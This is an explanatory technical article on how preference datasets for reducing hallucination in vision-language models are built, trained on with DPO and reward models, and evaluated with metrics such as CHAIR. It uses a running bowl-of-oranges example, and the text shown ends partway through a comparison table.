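# Preference datasets for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, and how well they generalise

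## What is a preference dataset, and why use one against hallucination?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and discuss pictures. The answers are fluent but often wrong about the image. For example, a caption may mention a chair where there is none. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. One remedy is a preference dataset, which developers use to train a model towards faithful answers. It contains pairs of responses, each pair written for the same image and prompt, with a label on the more faithful response.

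### How a vision-language model works

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for input words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is one of the simplest examples. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Its connector is a single matrix, which maps each image vector to a vector of the same length as those that represent words. The language model, Vicuna, receives these mapped vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. Like any language model, it then computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before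 it. Recent models are much larger but keep this layout. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and a language model with 235 billion parameters in the largest version.

The language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any images. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written those answers from captions and object coordinates.

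### Why models describe what is not there

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) sorts hallucinations into three types, and *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) uses the same ones. In an object hallucination, the model mentions an object that is not in the image. In an attribute hallucination, it identifies an object correctly but gets a property wrong, such as calling a denim jacket leather. In a relation hallucination, it identifies the objects correctly but misstates how they relate, such as saying a man is riding a horse when he is standing beside it.

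The usual explanation for hallucination is that the language model relies on which things normally occur together. Plates often come with forks, so the model may mention a fork that isn't in the image. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists co-occurrence as one of three main factors, alongside the model's uncertainty and the position of the object in the response. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines whether relations show the same effect, with false relations tending to accompany particular subjects, objects or neighbouring relations.

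Counting clearly shows models' habit of giving the usual answer instead of the visible one when the two differ. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models missed a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures.

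The evidence is mixed on the usual explanation, that the language model is to blame. *NoLan* (2026) supports it. When models hallucinated objects, the vision encoder, tested alone, could still detect whether the object was present, and the full model's output was closer than usual to that of its language model. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) instead attributes 80% of object hallucinations to visual bias and only 8.6% to the language prior, because most false objects did not persist once heavy noise hid the picture. In one example, the false word "television" is linked to the region of the image that holds a microwave. For attributes, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) measured how strongly three models leaned towards "yes" when a blank grey image replaced the real one. That leaning barely predicted the models' errors on the real images (correlations of 0.07 to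 0.18). The paper also reports that the "visual signal" strongly predicts errors, but this finding carries little weight because that signal is the model's own margin between "yes" and "no" on the real image, and the sign of the margin is the answer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a generic word ("animal" for "parrot"), accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture triggers the usual count. A test that blanks or obscures the image removes that trigger, so it can miss a learned association that needs a picture to activate it.

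Preference data is practical because it can be used to penalise a false statement without first establishing what caused it. But if the evidence for "rubber" rather than "leather" never reaches the output in usable form, as Zhang and colleagues argue for some materials, penalising "leather" will presumably not enable the model to answer "rubber" correctly.

### What imitation leaves out

The standard way to teach a model to answer well is supervised fine-tuning, that is, imitation of good answers. For an input $x$ (image and prompt together) and a reference answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training loss is

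$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reference answer before token $i$. Suppose the reference has "a red bus" and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6. The loss on that token is 0.51. It is 0.51 if the other 0.4 lies on "crimson", and it is 0.51 if the other 0.4 lies on "blue". A harmless synonym and a hallucination cost the same. The preceding words also always come from the reference, so the model gets no feedback on the sentences it would have written itself. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, makes the general complaint: fine-tuning of this kind does not penalise hallucination and cannot use negative feedback.

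*Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of further training LLaVA-1.5, using 10,000 examples from each of three sources. The first version of the model continued to imitate reference answers. The second learned from pairs, with the reference answer as the better response and the model's own answer as the worse one. The third imitated the reference answers plus extra questions and answers about the model's own mistakes. For example, if the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, its training data included the question "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No". The figures are the summed gains over the starting model on three hallucination benchmarks.

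| Source of the examples | Imitation only | Pairs (reference over own answer) | Imitation plus corrections of own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book covers (OCRVQA) | −1.6 | +0.6 | +8.9 |
| Short captions (TextCaps) | +2.4 | +3.9 | +9.9 |
| Long answers (LLaVA-150k) | +5.1 | +1.3 | +11.8 |

Training on preference pairs beats plain imitation in two comparisons and loses in one, so it is not always better. Information about the model's own errors helps most consistently. Preference pairs are one way to provide that information, but Zhu and colleagues show that they are not the only way.

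### The preference pair

A preference pair consists of an image, a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), the image shows a flock of birds and the prompt asks what the flock is doing. The chosen response describes the birds flying over a grassy field, with some landing on the ground. The rejected response describes them perched on the branches of a large tree, with some taking off.

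Both sentences are good English, similar in length, and similarly plausible descriptions of what birds do, so you can only tell which is correct by looking at the picture. Pairs meant to reduce hallucination should work this way, though many don't.

The "chosen" label also means only that a response is better than the other one in its pair, so a chosen response can still contain errors. The published datasets that Amirloo and colleagues review range from 5,700 to 80,000 pairs. Some builders form pairs by ranking several sampled responses, while others correct a flawed response or insert errors into a good one.

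### From pairs to a score

A reward model turns such labels into numbers. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a last layer that outputs one score, $r(x, y)$, for response $y$ to input $x$. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write $y^+$ for the chosen and $y^-$ for the rejected response. The probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ is

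$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model gives the grassy field 2.0 and the tree 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.818, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.182 and the loss rises to 1.70. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and a pair scored in the wrong order affects them more than one scored in the right order.

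The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same loss of 0.20, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and this loss does not make scores comparable across images.

### Training with a score, and without one

With a reward model in hand, a developer can train the vision-language model to write responses that score well. The objective is

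$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses from $\pi_\theta$, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation, accurate at best on text similar to its training data, and a model that optimises the score without the penalty can learn to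 write bad responses that score highly.

Developers usually optimise this objective with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This training takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. The objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around, and the reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the image and prompt. Both responses in a pair share the image and prompt, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other.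 What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides the probability of a whole response under the model in training by its probability under the frozen reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the grassy field response by 3 and lowers that of the tree response by 12. Multiplying the gap of 15 by $\beta$ gives 1.5, so the loss is again 0.20.

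The DPO loss directly penalises the model for making the rejected response more probable. But if the chosen response had lost 5 and the rejected one 20, the loss would also be 0.20. The loss depends on the gap between the two changes, so the chosen response can become less probable even as the loss improves. The initial probability of the responses also matters, which is why later work recommends on-policy data, meaning responses that the model being trained would be likely to produce.

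The same pairs can be used for DPO or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes DPO as a single stage that is generally stable and needs fewer resources, while reinforcement learning allows more elaborate rewards. A reward model can also be used for best-of-$n$ selection, which leaves the vision-language model's weights unchanged. The vision-language model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each answer then takes $n$ times as much compute to generate, and if all $n$ responses contain the invented tree, selection cannot remove it.

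### Two senses of "generalise"

A preference dataset can "generalise" in two senses, which need separate tests. One is that a vision-language model trained on it hallucinates less even on new images and new kinds of question. For example, a model trained on pairs about birds and buses would also invent fewer boats when a user asks about a picture of a harbour. The test is to have the model write about new images and count the false statements.

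The other concerns the reward model and doesn't require a new image. If all its training pairs came from people correcting a model's mistakes, we can test it on two unedited model responses about the same flock of birds and check whether it scores the faithful one higher. A reward model that has learned to compare text with images should pass, but one that has learned to recognise corrected sentences would have no basis for choosing, even if it ranked every pair in its own dataset correctly.

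## How are the preference pairs built?

To compare the ways of building preference pairs, we can follow one picture through all of them. Amirloo and colleagues use a photograph of a bowl of oranges on a wooden dining table, with a request to describe it in detail. A faithful caption, in shortened form, is:

> A bowl of oranges stands in the centre of a wooden table. More oranges lie around it.

A model that relies on what usually accompanies oranges might write instead:

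> A bowl of oranges stands in the centre of a wooden table. There is a banana next to it.

In this example, the photograph contains no banana. The responses to it below are invented for illustration, except those identified as model outputs.

For each procedure, it matters which of the two texts was edited, because a reward model may learn to recognise the editing instead of checking whether the objects described are in the image.

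### Ranking unedited responses

The most direct method is to sample two responses and ask which is better. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built the LLaVA-RLHF dataset this way in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They took 10,000 conversations about images that they had kept out of fine-tuning, removed the last answer from each, and sampled new answers from their own fine-tuned version of LLaVA, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Crowdworkers saw the image and two answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If they judged that a tie, they chose the answer that was more helpful or less incorrect. The comparisons cost $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each.

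In the oranges example, the caption that mentions the banana loses. If both captions mention it, the second question decides, and the chosen caption still has a banana in it. If neither does, the label records only which caption is more helpful. A dataset built this way therefore contains some pairs that have nothing to do with hallucination, and the builder can't do much about it because the pairs are limited to what the model writes. The advantage is that the model wrote both captions, so there are no edits to show which one was preferred.

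In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They collected 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images, including ordinary photographs, documents and medical scans. For each prompt, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of twelve and had each write a response. GPT-4V rated every response for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and explained its ratings. In each pair of responses, the researchers marked the one with the higher average rating as chosen, and they dropped ties. The dataset has 399,400 pairs, or just under five per prompt, where four responses would allow six. The ratings cost about 0.4 cents per prompt.

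Averaging the ratings can make the less faithful response the chosen one. Suppose one model describes the table at length, including the banana, and gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics. Another writes only "A bowl of oranges" and gets 2, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.33 and 4.00, so the caption with the banana is chosen. The faithfulness rating may also partly reflect helpfulness. Li and colleagues found that the two ratings had much the same distribution, and suggest that a response that seems helpful also gets more credit for being faithful.

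GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool. It gave its own responses an average score of 4.70, while the next best model got 3.95. It probably was the strongest model, but a judge that rates its own writing is hardly neutral. Many of the pairs must also set GPT-4V's style against that of a much weaker model. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4V's judgements against those of human annotators on 200 comparisons. It agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But the comparisons were about overall quality, so this figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4V detects a mention of an object that isn't in the image.

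In *RLAIF-V* (2024), the model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt, and the builders split each response into separate claims, such as "a bowl of oranges stands on the table" and "there is a banana next to the bowl". A labelling model scores each claim separately, and the combined scores decide which response is chosen. He, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* that splitting helps because even a moderately capable model can judge a small claim fairly reliably, so the builders do not need to pay for a proprietary judge. In one version of *RLAIF-V*, the same open model, OmniLMM, both wrote and labelled the responses.

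The dataset has 22,000 pairs, but He et al. put the total effort at the equivalent of 88,000. The effort is greater because the developers train a model on one set of pairs, let the improved model write new responses, and build the pairs again.

An object detector can also do the ranking. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, call their method CHAIR-DPO, after a metric for false objects in captions. They take a conversation from LLaVA's training data, cut it off at a random turn, and have the model that they want to train write two answers. The detector lists the objects in the image, and each answer $y$ gets the score

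$$\text{CHAIR}_i(y) = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that are not on the list}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

The faithful caption mentions a bowl, oranges, a table and oranges again, all of them on the list, so it scores 0 out of 4. The other caption mentions a bowl, oranges, a table and a banana, which is not on the list, so that caption scores 1 out of 4, or 0.25. The caption with the lower score becomes the preferred one. Dropping the ties left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B.

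Scoring captions with an object detector takes little compute and needs no large judge, but it checks only what the detector can recognise. If two captions name the same objects but one wrongly puts the oranges under the table, they get the same score and can't form a preference pair. Objects outside the detector's fixed set of classes don't affect the score. If the detector misses a small object that is in the image, a caption that correctly mentions it is penalised.

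### Correcting a response

If every sampled response mentions the banana, ranking them cannot produce a chosen response without that error, but editing one can. For the RLHF-V dataset, which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RLHF-V*, annotators corrected the errors in model responses. An annotator would change "There is a banana next to it" to "There are more oranges next to it" and leave the first sentence alone. The corrected caption is the chosen response, and the model's original is the rejected one.

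The pair now shows where the error is as well as which caption is better, because the texts match everywhere else. RLHF-V trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the corrected text. At first, the responses all came from one model, Muffin, and the prompts came from a conversation dataset called UniMM-Chat. Later releases added other models and sources, and the dataset grew from 1,400 pairs to 5,700. It is still small because people have to find and fix every error.

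HA-DPO ("hallucination-aware DPO"), the method of *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), uses GPT-4 to correct descriptions of images from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and described the objects in detail. According to Nam and Jeong's summary in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), a vision-language model describes the image, then GPT-4 uses the annotations to find and revise unsupported claims. The revised description is the preferred response in the pair, and the original is the rejected one. Presumably the pairs are only as accurate as the annotations. If nobody marked a small spoon on the table, GPT-4 might delete a true mention of it.

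*Beyond Hallucinations* requires the two texts in a pair to be consistent in style, an early precaution against an editor's wording indicating which text is preferred. It also adds a term to the training loss, $L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is an ordinary imitation loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term is meant to keep training stable and stop the model from losing other abilities.

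NLF is a larger dataset of the same kind, with 63,000 pairs. According to Amirloo and colleagues, its builders had GPT-4 criticise and refine responses from their own model, DRESS, and used the refined versions as the chosen responses.

In all three datasets, the rejected response is an error that a model actually made, which is the kind of error training should penalise. The chosen response, however, is partly written by annotators or GPT-4. A reward model could therefore learn to favour their phrasing, because that preference would agree with every label in its training data.

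### Corrupting a good answer

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) works in the opposite direction. Its dataset, POVID, starts from 17,000 randomly selected examples in LLaVA's instruction data and takes the reference answers as the chosen responses. GPT-4V then rewrites each answer to introduce mistakes. For captions, its instructions ask for errors such as wrong attributes and incorrect relationships. For questions that need reasoning, they ask for bad reasoning built on a hallucinated detail. The faithful caption of the oranges stays as it is, and the rejected version might be:

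> A bowl of oranges and bananas stands at the edge of a wooden table. More oranges lie around it.

Nobody has to compare the two captions, because the rejected one is made by adding errors to the reference answer. This makes corruption easy to scale, but it depends on the reference answer being right. LLaVA's reference answers were generated by text-only models without access to the images. Sun and colleagues found that some of these answers do not match the image, so they used only the first question of each conversation in their reinforcement learning. In POVID, such an answer becomes the chosen response despite its hallucination, and GPT-4V adds more errors to make the rejected one.

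The inserted mistakes may also be the wrong ones to train on. He et al. compared errors inserted by an external model with errors made by the model being trained. The external model inserted some types of error more often than others, while the trained model's own errors were spread fairly evenly across types. If a model often misjudges positions but seldom invents objects, training it on thousands of captions with invented objects will do little for its main weakness. The model could also learn the reverse of the shortcut in corrected data, because the text GPT-4V has edited is always the rejected response here.

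### Obscuring the image

POVID makes another rejected response by letting the model hallucinate. It adds random noise to the pixels, over 500 steps by default, until the picture is hard to make out. The model being trained then predicts the caption again, one token at a time. At each position it receives the noisy picture and the correct caption up to that point, rather than its own earlier predictions.

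Suppose the correct caption begins "A bowl of oranges", and the oranges in the image are blurred. After "A bowl of", the model may predict "apples". It then predicts the next word from the correct text, "A bowl of oranges", so the mistake does not affect later words. The aim is to get errors only at the few words that depend on the image.

Amirloo and colleagues found that this often produces nonsense, because the method can replace only some of the tokens in a name. For a photograph of a parking meter, they got "a blalla meter". Training the model not to write such phrases has little benefit, because it would rarely write them anyway. The right amount of noise also differed from image to image.

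Training then has one chosen and two rejected responses to combine. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the POVID loss, for one example, as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_n \mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_n \mid x_n)}\right)$$

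where $y^-_t$ is GPT-4V's corrupted answer, $y^-_n$ the answer from the noisy image, $x_n$ the input with that image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. The released code does something else, as Amirloo and colleagues point out: it computes an ordinary DPO loss for each rejected response and averages the two. The difference is not trivial. In the formula, a large drop in the probability of GPT-4V's version can make the loss small even if the other rejected response has not become any less likely. In the average, each of them has to fall behind the chosen response separately.

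Amirloo and colleagues propose *Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling* as an improvement. It leaves the image's pixels unchanged and instead masks visual tokens in the model's attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For each visual token, the procedure draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the token visible only if the number is at least a threshold $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.99$, the value used in the final experiments, about 1% of the visual tokens remain visible. They suggest that such a high threshold works best because their model, LLaVA 1.6, represents the same image content many times over.

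Without a mask, the model correctly identifies the parking meter. It reports a mailbox with $\rho$ at 0.98, a fire hydrant at 0.99, and a person's face when every visual token is hidden. Noisy pixels instead tend to make the model comment on the noise, for example by describing a "blurry photograph", which is a poor imitation of a normal hallucination.

The rejected response should also stay close to the chosen one. The procedure therefore splits each sentence of the reference answer at a random point, and the model, with the mask on, completes the sentence from there. It sees the correct version of all earlier sentences, so each completion starts fresh. For the picture of the oranges, Amirloo and colleagues report these completions:

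| Given from the reference | What the model added |
|---|---|
| The table, up to "on which" | "a pile of oranges has been neatly arranged" |
| The bowl in the centre of the table | "and the oranges are arranged in a circular pattern around it" |
| "In addition," | "there is a single banana on the table" |

Many reference answers are very short, and an opening "yes" largely determines the rest of a reply. When the part of the answer given to the model starts with "yes" or "no", the procedure swaps that word for its opposite half the time.

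Finally, a separate network turns the whole rejected response and the reference into vectors and measures their similarity. If the similarity exceeds 0.97, the procedure draws a new mask and new split points and tries again. After a set number of failures (five in the worked example), the model writes the response without following the reference.

None of these steps needs an annotator or a stronger model. But the similarity check only detects that the meaning has changed, and a changed caption can still be true. The banana is a useful error, but the oranges around the bowl might well lie in a rough circle, so that detail may not be an error at all. Training treats the two alike. As in POVID's other pairs, the chosen response is the unchanged reference, and the rejected one combines text from the reference with the model's additions.

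### Putting a hint in the prompt

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that mislead a model by assuming an absent object is in the image, such as "What colour is the banana next to the bowl?" when there is no banana. Its method, HalluVL-DPO, builds preference pairs by using hints to make a model answer such questions both well and badly.

The pairs are built from artificial images, whose contents can be specified. GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites an ordinary caption as a prompt for an image generator, and lists objects that should be in the image and plausible objects that should not. A detector then checks both lists against the generated image. This left about 27,400 images and more than 100,000 questions for each of the two models trained. The training runs used 20,000 pairs.

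To make a pair, the builders ask the model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with one. If the question is what colour the banana is, and the image has no banana, the model may answer that it is yellow. With a hint that there is no banana, it may answer that the image doesn't show one. The second answer becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected one. If the model would answer correctly without a hint, a false hint can produce the rejected response instead. The model writes both answers, although the hint changes what it would normally write. If the model ignores the hint, the two answers may not differ in the intended way.

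For long descriptions, a hint on one side alone turned out to affect length as well as content. Khayatan and colleagues measured it for Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two models:

| How the builders made the two descriptions | Chosen, average tokens | Rejected, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for one response only | 95 | 185 |
| Opposite hints for the two responses | 106 | 103 |
| False sentence inserted into a finished description | 173 | 172 |

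In the first row, a model can largely satisfy the loss by writing less. Training only on descriptions of this kind made captions more than 70% shorter. For example, a caption that stops after "A bowl of oranges" avoids hallucinating a banana but also omits the table.

The remedy in the second row uses a hint for each response, one correct and one false. In the third row, the model writes a normal description, and the builders pick one sentence from it, favouring later ones. They replace it with a sentence that says an absent object is there ("There is a banana visible in the image") and let the model continue from that point. The rejected response is therefore an edited text, as in POVID, but the model writes everything after the edit.

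Some of the length difference remains in the final dataset. By the stated proportions, 6,000 of the 20,000 pairs are descriptions, and a third of those, or 2,000, still come from hints on one side. A separate group of pairs targets attributes. For these, another language model turns a correct answer, such as "the bowl is blue", into a wrong one, such as "the bowl is red", without changing the style.

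In a variant of the method, GPT5-mini also grades how much the two responses differ in meaning, from 1 for a near paraphrase to 3 when one mentions an object that the other doesn't. The grade multiplies the DPO loss for that pair, so pairs that differ in the objects they mention count for more than pairs that differ only in phrasing.

Nam and Jeong use a hint to improve the responses rather than to mislead the model. In their method, ViPSy, the model in training writes eight captions of one image, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture. A large judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that each new picture shares with the original, then merges the eight lists into one.

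If one of the eight captions mentions a banana, the generator will probably draw one, but the judge should leave it off the list because the original image has no banana. The bowl and the oranges appear in repeated comparisons. The model then receives the original image with the merged list and writes eight more captions. The judge picks the best grounded of these as the chosen response and the worst grounded as the rejected one. Training uses the ordinary prompt and the original image, without the list.

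The judge is still necessary because a correct list does not guarantee a correct caption. In a published example, the list helps the model place a bicycle on the left of the scene in one response, but in another the model puts it on the right and invents a second bicycle. Nam and Jeong repeated the selection with two other judges, which agreed with the original on 98.4% and 95.8% of the choices. The labels therefore depend little on the choice of judge, though judges with similar training may miss the same errors. The dataset has 7,000 pairs based on Visual Genome photographs, and nobody edits either response.

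### Replacing statements in both responses

He and colleagues accept that editing is useful and apply it to both sides. Their method, topic-level preference rewriting (TPR), has five steps:

1. The model in training writes several captions of the image and splits them into short statements, each about one thing.
2. The builders group statements about the same topic. Two statements belong together if the model says that they describe the same topic and if they also match the same regions of the image. The comparison of regions keeps apart, for example, two bowls that the captions describe in similar words.
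3. To get more alternatives, the model turns each statement into a question, such as "What is next to the bowl?", and answers it several times.
4. A labelling model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, receives every alternative as a yes-or-no question. The score is $S = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$, the probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
5. The builders take one of the original captions as a template. The model rewrites it once with high-scoring statements and once with low-scoring ones, keeping the style and structure.

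Suppose the labelling model answers "Are there more oranges next to the bowl?" with a probability of 0.90 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", and answers a similar question about the banana with 0.15 and 0.80. Subtracting the "no" probability from the "yes" probability gives scores of 0.85 for the oranges and −0.65 for the banana, so the oranges go into the chosen caption and the banana into the rejected one.

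Because the model has rewritten both captions from the same template, traces of rewriting no longer indicate which one is better. The errors are also the model's own, whereas in POVID they are written by GPT-4V. Any bias in the labelling model can still affect every label. If it tends to answer "yes" to statements about what is usually on a dining table, those statements will end up in the chosen caption even when they are false.

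The builders can also control how hard a pair is. In the basic version, the rejected caption uses the lowest-scoring alternative for each topic. A second version does this for its first 12,000 pairs, then uses less obvious errors for the remaining 8,000, drawn first from the lowest fifth of the scores and later from the next fifth. For example, a caption that wrongly mentions an elephant on the dining table would appear early in training, and one that wrongly mentions a tangerine among the oranges would appear near the end.

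### The datasets side by side

The table groups the datasets by which text carries the edits. HalluVL-DPO appears between groups because its pairs come from several procedures.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of prompts and images | Who wrote the chosen response | Who wrote the rejected response | Who or what judged | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 | LLaVA conversations | Fine-tuned LLaVA | Fine-tuned LLaVA | Crowdworkers | Neither |
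| VLFeedback | 399,400, from 82,400 prompts | Existing instruction datasets | One of 12 models | One of 12 models | GPT-4V | Neither |
| RLAIF-V | 22,000, rebuilt over several rounds | Public image datasets | Model in training | Model in training | Open labelling model, claim by claim | Neither |
| CHAIR-DPO | 70,000 and 77,000, for two models | LLaVA conversations | Model in training | Model in training | Object detector | Neither |
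| ViPSy | 7,000 | Visual Genome | Model in training, with a list of objects | Model in training, with the same list | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Neither |
| HalluVL-DPO | 20,000 | Generated images | Model in training, with a correct hint or none | Model in training, with a false hint or none; or an altered answer | Fixed by the hint or alteration | Neither in some pairs, rejected in others |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | UniMM-Chat, later also others | Muffin or another model, with human repairs | The same model, unrepaired | Human annotators | Chosen |
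| HA-DPO | – | Visual Genome | A vision-language model, with GPT-4's repairs | The same model, unrepaired | GPT-4, using human annotations | Chosen |
| POVID | 17,000 | LLaVA conversations | Reference answer | Reference answer with GPT-4V's errors | Fixed by the corruption | Rejected |
| Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling | 5,000 in the main experiments | Prompts from POVID or VLFeedback | Reference or top-ranked answer | The same answer, partly rewritten by the model in training | Fixed by the corruption | Rejected |
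| TPR | 20,000 | Seven public datasets | Model in training, with high-scoring statements | Model in training, with low-scoring statements | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Both |

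## How is a reduction in hallucination measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Researchers test a preference dataset by training a model on it and looking for false statements in the model's answers. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most papers rely on automatic tests. Some count the objects in a caption, some consist of yes/no questions about an image, and some use a language model as a grader. Each kind misses certain errors, and some of the answer keys are wrong.

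### Counting false objects in captions

The oldest of these tests is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. Its per-object version, $\text{CHAIR}_i$, is the score described earlier, the share of object mentions that are false. The per-caption version is:

$$ \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

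The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Annotators outlined the objects from 80 categories in each photograph, and other people wrote captions. To score a new caption, a program turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the categories, so that "player" counts as a person. A rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

An object counts as present if it appears in the outlines or in the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both because, with only one, the program marked too many correct mentions as false. People leave many objects out of their captions, and the outlines follow narrow definitions. COCO has a category for dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for a coffee table.

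Some papers add a third number, recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. According to *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), it is meant to check that a model hasn't reduced hallucination by leaving things out.

Suppose the photograph of the oranges has ten annotated kinds of object: a bowl, oranges, a dining table, a cup, a knife, a bottle, a fork, a spoon, a vase and a person. A model writes:

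> A bowl of oranges stands on a dining table with a cup, a knife and a bottle. There is a banana next to it and a chair behind it.

The caption names eight objects, and two of them, the banana and the chair, are absent. The table compares it with two possible improvements.

| Caption | Objects named | Absent objects | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | Counts as hallucinated in $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
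| The original | 8 | 2 | 2/8 = 25% | Yes | 6/10 = 60% |
| The original without the banana and the chair | 6 | 0 | 0% | No | 6/10 = 60% |
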